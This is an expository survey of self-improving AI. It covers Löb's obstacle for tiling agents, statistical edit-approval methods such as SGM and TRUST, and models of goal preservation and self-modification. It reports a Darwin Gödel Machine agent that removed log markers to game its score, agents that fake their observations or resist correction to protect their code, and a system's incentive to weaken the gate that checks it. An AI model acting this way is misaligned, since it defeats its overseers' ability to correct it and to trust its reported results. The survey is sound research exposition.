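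Nobody has run a Gödel machine at a useful scale. A decade after Schmidhuber proposed the machine, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that it had not yet been implemented. Besides the computation needed to search for a proof, the machine needs axioms strong enough to determine whether a rewrite is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the main practical difficulty as obtaining the required model and proof for complex learning systems. A designer can list every weight of a language model exactly, but no known axioms describe what its users will ask or which answers will help them.

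Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness results imply that some useful rewrites can't be proved useful, so a Gödel machine has to ignore those rewrites. Schmidhuber considers this a minor limitation because the results concern infinite ranges of cases, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events, and because humans can't prove unprovable statements either.

### Löb's theorem

Even if the machine could find every proof instantly, it would still have trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

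Let $T$ be a system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The statement $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ then means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes this for every $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

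In other words, $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can prove that statement anyway.

The derivation uses three facts about provability. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. $T$ proves that it can combine proofs: from $\Box(\varphi \to \chi)$ and $\Box\varphi$ it can conclude $\Box\chi$. Finally, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. The derivation also needs a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, which the technique behind the quine can supply. It amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$":

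$$T \text{ proves } \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi).$$

Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

1. $T$ proves $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, from the definition of $\psi$.
2. $T$ therefore proves $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, by the first two facts.
3. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, by the third fact, so it also proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
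4. Together with the supposition, this gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
5. But that is exactly what $\psi$ states, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore also $\Box\psi$.
6. From steps 4 and 5, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

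### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to agents that build their own successors. They called these agents tiling agents because each generation should reproduce the important features of the last, like a repeating tile. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot prove this when its successors share its axioms.

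Suppose agent A takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe. A is considering a successor, B, which follows the same rule, also using $T$, but finds proofs faster. Let $S_b$ be the statement that action $b$ is safe.

1. A can read B's code and prove that B takes $b$ only if $T$ proves $S_b$, which gives $\Box S_b$.
2. To approve B, A has to prove that if B takes $b$, then $S_b$ is true.
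3. The missing link is $\Box S_b \to S_b$, and A needs it for every action B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this link only for actions that it can already prove safe.
5. For any other action, A would have to prove that B will never take it, for example because B will find no proof of $S_b$.

A can't complete step 5 by proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that $T$ fails to prove something would also prove that $T$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within $T$ if $T$ is consistent. If B's search has a time limit, A could run the whole search and see what B finds, but A would then have to do all of B's work and foresee every situation B might face.

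A successor is most useful when its predecessor can't predict each of its actions. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, because they could then play just as well. They can still expect it to win, because they know what it is trying to achieve and how it chooses moves. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called such abstract reasoning about a more capable successor Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Löbian obstacle blocks a straightforward version of it for agents that act only on proofs, since such an agent can know its successor's method perfectly and still be unable to conclude that the method is reliable.

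A designer could avoid the problem by letting A install any successor that keeps the same proof requirement, without having to prove that the requirement works. But the trust then comes from the designer, and no generation can improve the proof system.

The obstacle makes it harder to prove that some switches are worthwhile, but it does not refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only to switches that the machine has proved worthwhile. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner is valuable only if the rewrites are good, and the machine has no general proof that they are. It would need another argument for the change, such as that it frees computing time for other work.

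### Successors with weaker proof systems

An agent can trust a proof system weaker than its own. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus, for every statement $\varphi$, the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". $T_2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. None of these systems has such axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust.

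An agent that uses $T_3$ can therefore approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, and so on down to $T_0$. The last agent cannot approve a successor of the same kind. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, $T_1$ proves that $T_0$ is consistent, but $T_0$ does not. A designer who wants 200 rewrites could start with $T_{200}$, but the number of rewrites would still be limited, and the agent would lose mathematical strength with each one.

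Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, and today or tomorrow would be equally good. If it can prove that its successor will make sure someone presses the button, it can leave the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

### Trust in one's future beliefs

Another approach uses probability instead of certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It might give a difficult conjecture a 60% probability long before proving or refuting it.

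Such a reasoner has a form of self-trust. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the probability it assigns to $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $f(n)$ be a later day. Roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > 0.95\big) \gtrsim 0.95.$$

Even if the reasoner now thinks $\varphi$ unlikely, it gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on later being more than 95% sure of it. It expects its beliefs to change for good reasons, even without knowing what those reasons will be.

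The reasoner's trust in its future probabilities has to be slightly imprecise to avoid a paradox. Suppose the sentence is "on day $f(n)$, the reasoner will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give it a very low probability. Exact self-trust would instead require 0.5. The theorem avoids this conflict by letting the present reasoner refer to its future probability only with limited precision, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also explains. If the reasoner supposes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

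This result also has limitations. It holds in the limit as $n$ grows, so it does not guarantee that the beliefs on any particular day are reliable. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of a reasoner that keeps running the same program. An agent that wants to install a different program still has to show that the new program's beliefs deserve the same trust and that its actions will be good.

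### From proof to statistics

Schmidhuber used measured results before he turned to proof. In the 1990s he and his colleagues worked on a method that let a learner modify itself, checked at intervals whether the learner's reward was accelerating, and undid the modifications that had not led to an acceleration. Later systems that replaced proof with benchmarks, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also judge a change by its observed effects. This approach requires no axioms about the environment, but a lucky result can be mistaken for an improvement.

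Suppose a system tests 200 useless edits, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless edit by luck. On average, the system accepts

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

of them. The chance that it accepts none is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. If it also tests 10 useful edits and detects 80% of them, it accepts about 18 edits in total, and more than half of them are useless.

An error budget prevents this by limiting the total risk over all the tests. If the acceptable chance of making even one mistake in 200 tests is 5%, the system can run each test at a level of $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. The expected number of false acceptances then falls from 10 to 0.05. The chance of at least one is at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

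A system that does not know how many edits it will try can use a shrinking schedule. Wu and colleagues suggest giving test number $k$ the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the whole budget. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, however long the system continues.

A stricter level requires more evidence. One simple test that Wu and colleagues describe runs the old and new versions on $n$ problems and accepts the edit if

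$$\bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} > 0,$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average gain. For an observed gain of 5 percentage points, the number of problems needed is:

| Rule | Level of the test | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every test at 5% | 0.05 | About 2,400 |
| Equal shares for 200 tests | 0.00025 | About 6,600 |
| Shrinking schedule, test number 200 | 0.0000012 | About 10,900 |

The last test is 40,000 times as strict as the first but needs only about 4.5 times as many problems. The extra problems add little time if each takes a second, but a lot if each takes an hour of an agent's work.

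### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) turns this accounting into a procedure for approving edits:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the type of test.
3. It opens a numbered test and deducts the test's share of the budget before it sees any results.
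4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the evidence passes the required level.
5. It records the deduction even if the test fails or breaks off, and restarting the program does not reset the count.

The test can require less evidence if it works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and wagers part of it on each problem, gaining when the candidate does better than the current version and losing when it does worse. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The system can therefore check the stake as it goes and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 4,000 for $\alpha = 0.00025$.

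Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever installing a change that isn't an improvement stays within the budget. The system may use everything it has learnt to choose candidates, and the tests don't have to be independent. But each test must be valid for its candidate, and the system must not be able to rewrite the test or the record of the budget. If the measure of utility also stays the same throughout, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the system's utility never falls.

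This claim is weaker than what a Gödel machine proves. It covers only how two versions compare on one chosen objective, not the later edits each would lead to, and it does not guarantee that the system will find any improvement. But the approval step needs almost no self-knowledge. It treats both versions as black boxes, though it does need an exact count of the tests the system has run and a record of the data it has used.

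### What the budget buys

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a small problem with known answers: choosing among seven settings for a program that calculates areas under curves. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals each. When the system accepted any candidate that passed a quick screening on eight problems, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one change that was not an improvement. With SGM, none did, and the average final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but SGM used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level also prevented all such changes and reached the same success rate with slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from careful testing rather than from the shared error budget.

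In simulations with artificial scores, the budget reduced false acceptances. At least one occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of sequences with SGM, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with a plain 5% test for each candidate. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits with no effect rather than harmful ones. SGM also rejected more of the useful edits, and its final utility was lower in all four settings. With at most 512 observations per test, an edit with a real gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth test.

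These plain tests made far fewer mistakes than the calculation with 200 useless edits would suggest. That calculation assumes that every edit has exactly zero effect and that each test wrongly passes such an edit the full 5% of the time. Harmful edits pass much less often, and tests based on bets often have error rates below their nominal level. A budget matters most when a system tries a great many edits that do almost nothing.

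In the experiment closest to real self-modification, the system continued training an image classifier at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and picked the best result as its candidate. In the first round, the candidate correctly classified 3,941 test images that the current version got wrong, and the reverse happened for 954, so the system installed the candidate. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but on the test images it corrected 401 of the current version's errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the current version. Each test took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for all the training. Two decisions can show that the procedure runs, but not how often it would err over hundreds of edits. The revised paper treats the longer training runs from the October 2025 version as exploratory.

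A fixed budget can also stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a limit to how strong the fresh evidence from each test can be, the expected number of accepted edits is finite, even over an endless run. To keep accepting edits, the system needs ever larger tests or another valid source of evidence. It can't start a new budget without giving up the original guarantee.

### Limiting the share of bad edits

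A system may be able to tolerate a few bad edits among many good ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected share of bad edits among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting even one. In their method, TRUST, each accepted edit loosens the next test, because one mistake among ten accepted edits is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also rates each proposal, and the promising ones get a larger part of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the ratings are poor, because they affect only how the system divides the budget.

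The researchers compared ways of approving edits to an agent's scaffold, using three benchmarks and two language models. They ran each combination five times for 30 rounds. The figures below are averages over the six combinations:

| Approval rule | Final gain in percentage points | Share of accepted edits that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

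One version of SGM accepted no edits in these experiments and another accepted only three, because 200 validation problems rarely produced evidence that met their strict thresholds. The simple rule made many mistakes but still gained almost as much as TRUST, and it outperformed TRUST in two of the six combinations. TRUST's main advantage was stability. The agent's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and 5.0 points under the simple rule.

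TRUST's formal guarantee is much looser than these results. With the chosen settings, it guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted edits will each lower the score by 10 points or more. An edit that lowers the score by 9 points does not count as a violation, and several in a row could do serious damage. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in medical software. Gao and colleagues also reuse validation problems from round to round. They correct for the bias this can cause, but their proof assumes that the correction is large enough, and they cannot determine the right size from the data.

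### When improvement undermines learning

Even an edit that raises the score can leave the system less able to learn from evidence later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility–learning tension. They illustrate it with a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. At each step, it may raise the degree by one if that increases its utility. With degree 9, it can fit any labels on 10 points, even random ones. A perfect score on those points then provides no evidence about how well it will classify new ones, although each increase in degree looked like an improvement.

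The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of predictors can give every possible combination of labels. For polynomials of degree $d$ on a line, it is $d + 1$. Wang and colleagues prove that a system can learn reliably from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a version with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an endless series of such versions could include a predictor for every possible set of labels.

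Two-Gate is a proposed rule that sets two requirements for accepting an edit. The new version must belong to a collection, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. It must also reduce the error on validation data by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for chance and $\tau$ is the improvement the designer requires. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the collection has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 edits.

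The allowance for chance can be large. It is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. If the constant of proportionality is 1, $K$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 5%, then 10,000 examples give an $\varepsilon$ of 4.8 points. An edit would have to reduce the measured error by 9.6 points plus $\tau$. In exchange, the system can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits, because the bound covers the whole collection at once.

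The results assume that the data come independently from one unchanging source, and the analysis mostly considers changes to one part of the system at a time. The proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also assumes that the system's utility directly rewards extra flexibility. Wang and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that large neural networks often work well on new data despite a degree of flexibility that, under the theory, puts learning at risk. Their theorem describes when a guarantee exists for every possible source of data, so a system outside the limit may still learn well in practice. Nobody yet has a good way to calculate the limit for an agent that changes its tools, memory and code together.

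*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction. Feedback from people is also a limited sample, and a system that has made itself too flexible could satisfy every correction it receives and still not behave as intended in new cases.

Two-Gate works only if the system being checked cannot weaken the requirements. A system that seeks higher utility has a reason to remove a limit that blocks edits it expects to raise utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit. The last option needs another gate to check those changes, a problem they do not claim to have solved.

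## What a system must know about itself to keep its goals

Proofs and statistical tests use a fixed measure of success to compare a new version of a system with the old one. A system that can rewrite its goals could change that measure. Whether it would do so depends on whether it can predict how the change will affect its later actions, and whether it judges those actions by its present goals or its new ones.

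### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave an influential argument that most capable systems would protect their goals. A system chooses actions that serve the goals it has now. If it changes those goals, its future versions will work towards something else, and the present goals will probably go unmet. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious agent, gives it the goal of burning them, which is among the worst changes possible by the standard of its original goal.

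The same reasoning gives a system a motive to inspect itself. A faster algorithm would benefit it for as long as it runs, but the damage from a subtle change to its goals would last just as long. Omohundro therefore expected virtually every such system to model itself carefully before changing anything. He also expected it to spell out any goals its designers had left implicit in the code, so that its successors would continue to pursue those goals.

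He allowed for a few exceptions. A utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is, might refer to its own stored copy and give higher scores to outcomes where the system alters that copy. If the function took up a lot of memory, a system might delete parts it never expected to use. A system might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the system, and reveal this desire to its rivals to deter them.

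Haggstrom (2020) describes his paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on how dealings with other agents complicate the argument. For example, a machine that cares only about making paperclips might start to care about its programmers too, if they would otherwise switch it off. This change serves its original goal, because the machine makes more paperclips if it stays on.

### Actions that choose a successor

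Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. At each step $t$, the agent's action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \quad \text{or} \quad a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ u_{t+1}).$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece. The other part is either a policy $\pi_{t+1}$, which determines the next action, or a utility function $u_{t+1}$, which scores each possible history from 0 to 1. To stay unchanged, the agent picks its current policy or utility function again. Learning from experience does not count as self-modification in this model, because a single policy can specify a response to every possible history.

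The model lets the agent make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for less capable ones. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how, and that the modifications themselves don't affect the utility scores or the world's responses. That last assumption excludes the deterrent and the paperclip machine, since both gain from other agents' reactions to their new goals.

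### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they calculate $Q$, the value of an action. Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including step $t$, and let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the value of everything after step $t$ if policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the agent expects to observe.

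$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:} \quad Q^{\text{he}}(a_t) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_t)\big] \\
\text{Ignorant:} \quad Q_t^{\text{ig}}(a_t) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_t)\big] \\
\text{Realistic:} \quad Q_t^{\text{re}}(a_t) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h_t)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it selects through that step's action. Its best policy is to switch to a function that gives 1 to everything, because this yields $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total.

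An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, $u_t$, but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It provably assigns the same value to two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in one self-modification, so it is indifferent to what it turns itself into.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the new policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose its later actions. If its first policy is optimal, then for every history $h$ that its own choices can lead to,

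$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(\pi_1(h)\big).$$

Every later policy acts as well as the first one would have, judged by the original goals. Suppose instead that the agent installs a successor that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability, this successor has a lower expected score than the original policy, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was choosing optimally.

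The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that reaches the same decisions. Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

### A choice between two games of chess

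Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that can use a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Invented numbers illustrate how the three agents would respond.

Suppose an agent plays two games that count equally, and its utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins 60% of games when it tries and 10% when it moves at random. During the first game, which it tries to win, the agent can keep its utility function, switch to one that always gives 1, or erase the function so that every outcome gets 0. It cannot change the function again. Either change would give every outcome the same score, so the agent would have no reason to prefer any move, and we assume it would play the second game at random.

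| Choice | Value to a hedonistic agent | Value to an ignorant agent | Value to a realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Always give 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Erase the function | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the function that always gives 1 and wins 0.7 games on average. The realistic agent keeps its function and wins 1.2. The ignorant agent rates all three options equally. If it picks one at random, it wins 0.87 games on average and has a one-in-three chance of erasing its goal, which neither of the other agents would do.

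### Why ignorance is not a safeguard

In this model, a system that knows nothing about its own workings has no motive either to tamper with them or to protect them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy just as an edit to its code would. Withholding self-knowledge is therefore safe only if the system has no way to make a harmful change to itself, even by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that designers typically produce ignorant agents when they assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

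To keep its goals, an agent needs a self-model good enough to predict what its successor would do, and it must also judge that behaviour by its present goals. A hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its successor's behaviour would still switch to the function that always gives 1, because it does not judge by its present goals. An agent can build its self-model through inspection or experiment, but the standard it judges by is part of its design.

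A realistic agent also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist correction. If they intended it to learn its goals by updating the function with experience, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore that lowers its expected score.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational, because once the goal is gone, the agent is not failing to pursue any goal it has. The theorem still holds, since a realistic agent by definition scores the future by its present goals, but the objection weakens the case for expecting every intelligent agent to be realistic.

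### Agents that control their own observations

The theorem about realistic agents covers changes to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it. The chess agent could keep its goal of winning and still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did something similar when it removed the log markers its score depended on.

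Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility by giving agents a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to replace its own observations. They compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it would otherwise get an average reward of $\bar{r}$, it does this at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar{r})$. For an average reward of 0.6, that is about 71%.
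- A goal-seeking agent shows itself the observations that count as reaching its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for guessing its next observation, makes its observations easy to guess.
- A knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box, because signals it has written itself teach it little about the world outside.

Omohundro proposed preventing this kind of cheating by defining the goal as what should happen in the world rather than as a number in a register that counts victories. This is hard for an agent that can judge the world only by its observations. The goal of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent depends only on what it observes, so false observations from the box satisfy the goal as well as real ones would.

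Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a working delusion box already gets full reward, so the only remaining threat to that reward is a change to its program. In a simplified case, the only other program it can become is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to zero. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its original code, and it does nothing its designers wanted.

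Self-protection can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose one action has always caused the environment to delete the agent's program for a step. An agent whose only goal is survival will eventually stop trying that action, so it will never find out if the action later becomes safe. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with informal arguments, partly about special cases, rather than theorems.

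The companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) introduces the Simpleton Gambit, a test of whether an agent would ever modify itself to its own detriment. The agent can receive an extremely high reward by giving up the ability to choose its actions. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent would accept a genuine offer, but an agent that accepts by mistake can no longer act to improve its situation.

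For example, suppose that refusing yields 0.6 per step, a genuine offer yields 1 and a false one yields 0.1. An agent that is 60% sure the offer is genuine expects 0.64 per step from accepting, so it accepts, despite a 40% chance of getting only 0.1 per step permanently. The agent understands exactly what the modification would do to it but is uncertain about a fact about the world, namely whether the offer is genuine.

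### Small errors that grow

The realistic agent in the theorem always chooses the best available action, which no real system can do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replace it with an $\varepsilon$-optimiser, an agent whose choices at the start cost at most $\varepsilon$ in expected utility. Without self-modification, its loss stays within $\varepsilon$. With self-modification, its expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

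$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so a modification that will do great harm much later can look like a tiny mistake when the agent makes it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can achieve from any step onwards is 10. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit on the loss grows as follows:

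| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, or everything |

A modification can also cause a large loss that is rare enough for the agent to accept. Suppose a successor behaves perfectly unless it makes a particular observation, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring, after which it loses 9 of the 10 available points. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 might accept this successor.

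Errors in knowledge do not grow this way. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent always chooses the best action according to its beliefs, but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points, however long it runs. If instead its probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Such an agent never makes a change it believes is worse, so its successors are no more mistaken than it is.

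Errors in self-knowledge may still do harm. These results concern what the agent knows about its goals and environment, and they assume it knows exactly which policy it is installing. An agent that misjudged what a new policy would do might choose a bad one, and errors of choice are the kind that can grow. Knowing how large its own errors are might not help the agent either, because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, its reasoning about those errors would be as unreliable as the rest of its reasoning.

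These are worst-case limits. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody can correct it. If only the discounted total matters, the loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The result is worrying for designers who care about the distant future but use discounting to make the agent's calculations manageable.

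### Protecting a machine from itself

Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, asks whether people would be entitled to stop a machine, for its own good, from damaging itself by mistake. He imagines a future machine that is morally equivalent to a person, has desires and projects, and can read and rewrite its own code. The question does not arise for machines that are not persons, because in his view they have no good of their own to protect.

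Suber expects such machines to have precise tools for changing themselves long before they know precisely how to use them. A machine might soon work out how to enlarge its memory, but changing itself to make funnier jokes would probably take a lot of trial and error, which he compares to trial and error in brain surgery.

He distinguishes paternalism, which limits a person's freedom for that person's own good, from the protection of others, and says the two need different justifications. If a machine is flying a plane, for example, people may protect the passengers by stopping it from experimenting on itself, just as they forbid pilots to drink.

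The case for paternalism is that a machine can easily damage itself by mistake. A misplaced bracket could instantly leave it unable to notice the damage, let alone repair it. Suber borrows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a bridge he does not know is unsafe. Most people accept that one may stop him, and a machine that edits code it does not fully understand is in a similar position.

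On the other hand, people generally let competent adults knowingly take serious risks. Most would respect an 85-year-old cancer patient's decision to refuse chemotherapy. Self-modification is also a valuable freedom in itself. An alcoholic who wants to stop wanting alcohol faces a long struggle, but a machine that knew which lines of code produced a craving could change them. However, Suber notes that a machine would use this power to satisfy whichever desire was stronger, so one with a strong craving might instead remove its reluctance to indulge it.

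Suber describes a harder case, which he calls "desire surfing". A machine edits itself to satisfy one desire, and the edit has the side effect of giving it another, which leads to another edit, and so on. It may become something its original self would have found abhorrent, even though it agreed to every step. A realistic agent would refuse these edits if it could foresee the outcome, but Suber's machine cannot foresee it. If the result harms nobody else, he thinks outsiders have no right to prevent it, since many sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored.

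A machine can keep a back-up before making a change, but if the changed machine is competent and content, restoring the old version overrides its present judgement, much like "deprogramming" someone who has converted to another religion. The machine could agree in advance to a restoration, or make changes that expire after a set time. It could also experiment on a copy, but if the copy is a person too, deleting it might be murder.

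Suber concludes that a machine's greater freedom and greater vulnerability are opposing considerations, and he offers no general rule. But he holds that a competent machine person deserves the same respect for its risky choices as a competent human.

He proposes the "Mill Test" to recognise such a machine, which passes if it demands the right to modify itself without regulation and rebels when people deny it that right for its own good. The demand alone would be weak evidence from a language model, which could have learned it from human writing about freedom. Rebellion might be more convincing, but it could also endanger other people, giving them a reason to intervene other than the machine's own good.

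## Restricting what a system can read, propose and write

Whether or not people are entitled to stop a machine from changing itself, they can do so only with a restriction that works. Call a restriction tractable if it passes four tests:

1. Exactness. A designer can state it so precisely that nobody has to judge whether an action breaks it.
2. Outside enforcement. Something that the system cannot change enforces it.
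3. Checking. An inspector can find out whether it has held.
4. Usefulness. The system can still do its job.

The rule "The agent may not write to the folder that contains its tests" passes all four tests. The operating system can refuse the write, an inspector can compare the folder with a copy, and the agent can still edit everything else. "The agent may not make itself more dangerous" fails the first test because people would disagree about which edits count. Even a precise rule about behaviour can fail the third, since by Rice's theorem no checker can decide for every program whether it follows such a rule.

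### Machines without their own plans

Von Neumann's self-copying machine carries a complete description of itself. In 1992 Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle each proposed taking the description out. Their designs were for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom. In this "broadcast architecture", one computer holds the plans and a large number of small constructors hold none. Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders", according to Freitas and Merkle, because they can barely follow an instruction such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. They would reproduce as follows:

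1. The computer sends an instruction, for example as pressure changes in the surrounding fluid.
2. Every constructor carries it out and waits for the next one.
3. By the end of a long sequence, each constructor has assembled another.
4. The computer repeats the sequence, and the number of constructors doubles again. After 30 rounds, one has become about a billion.
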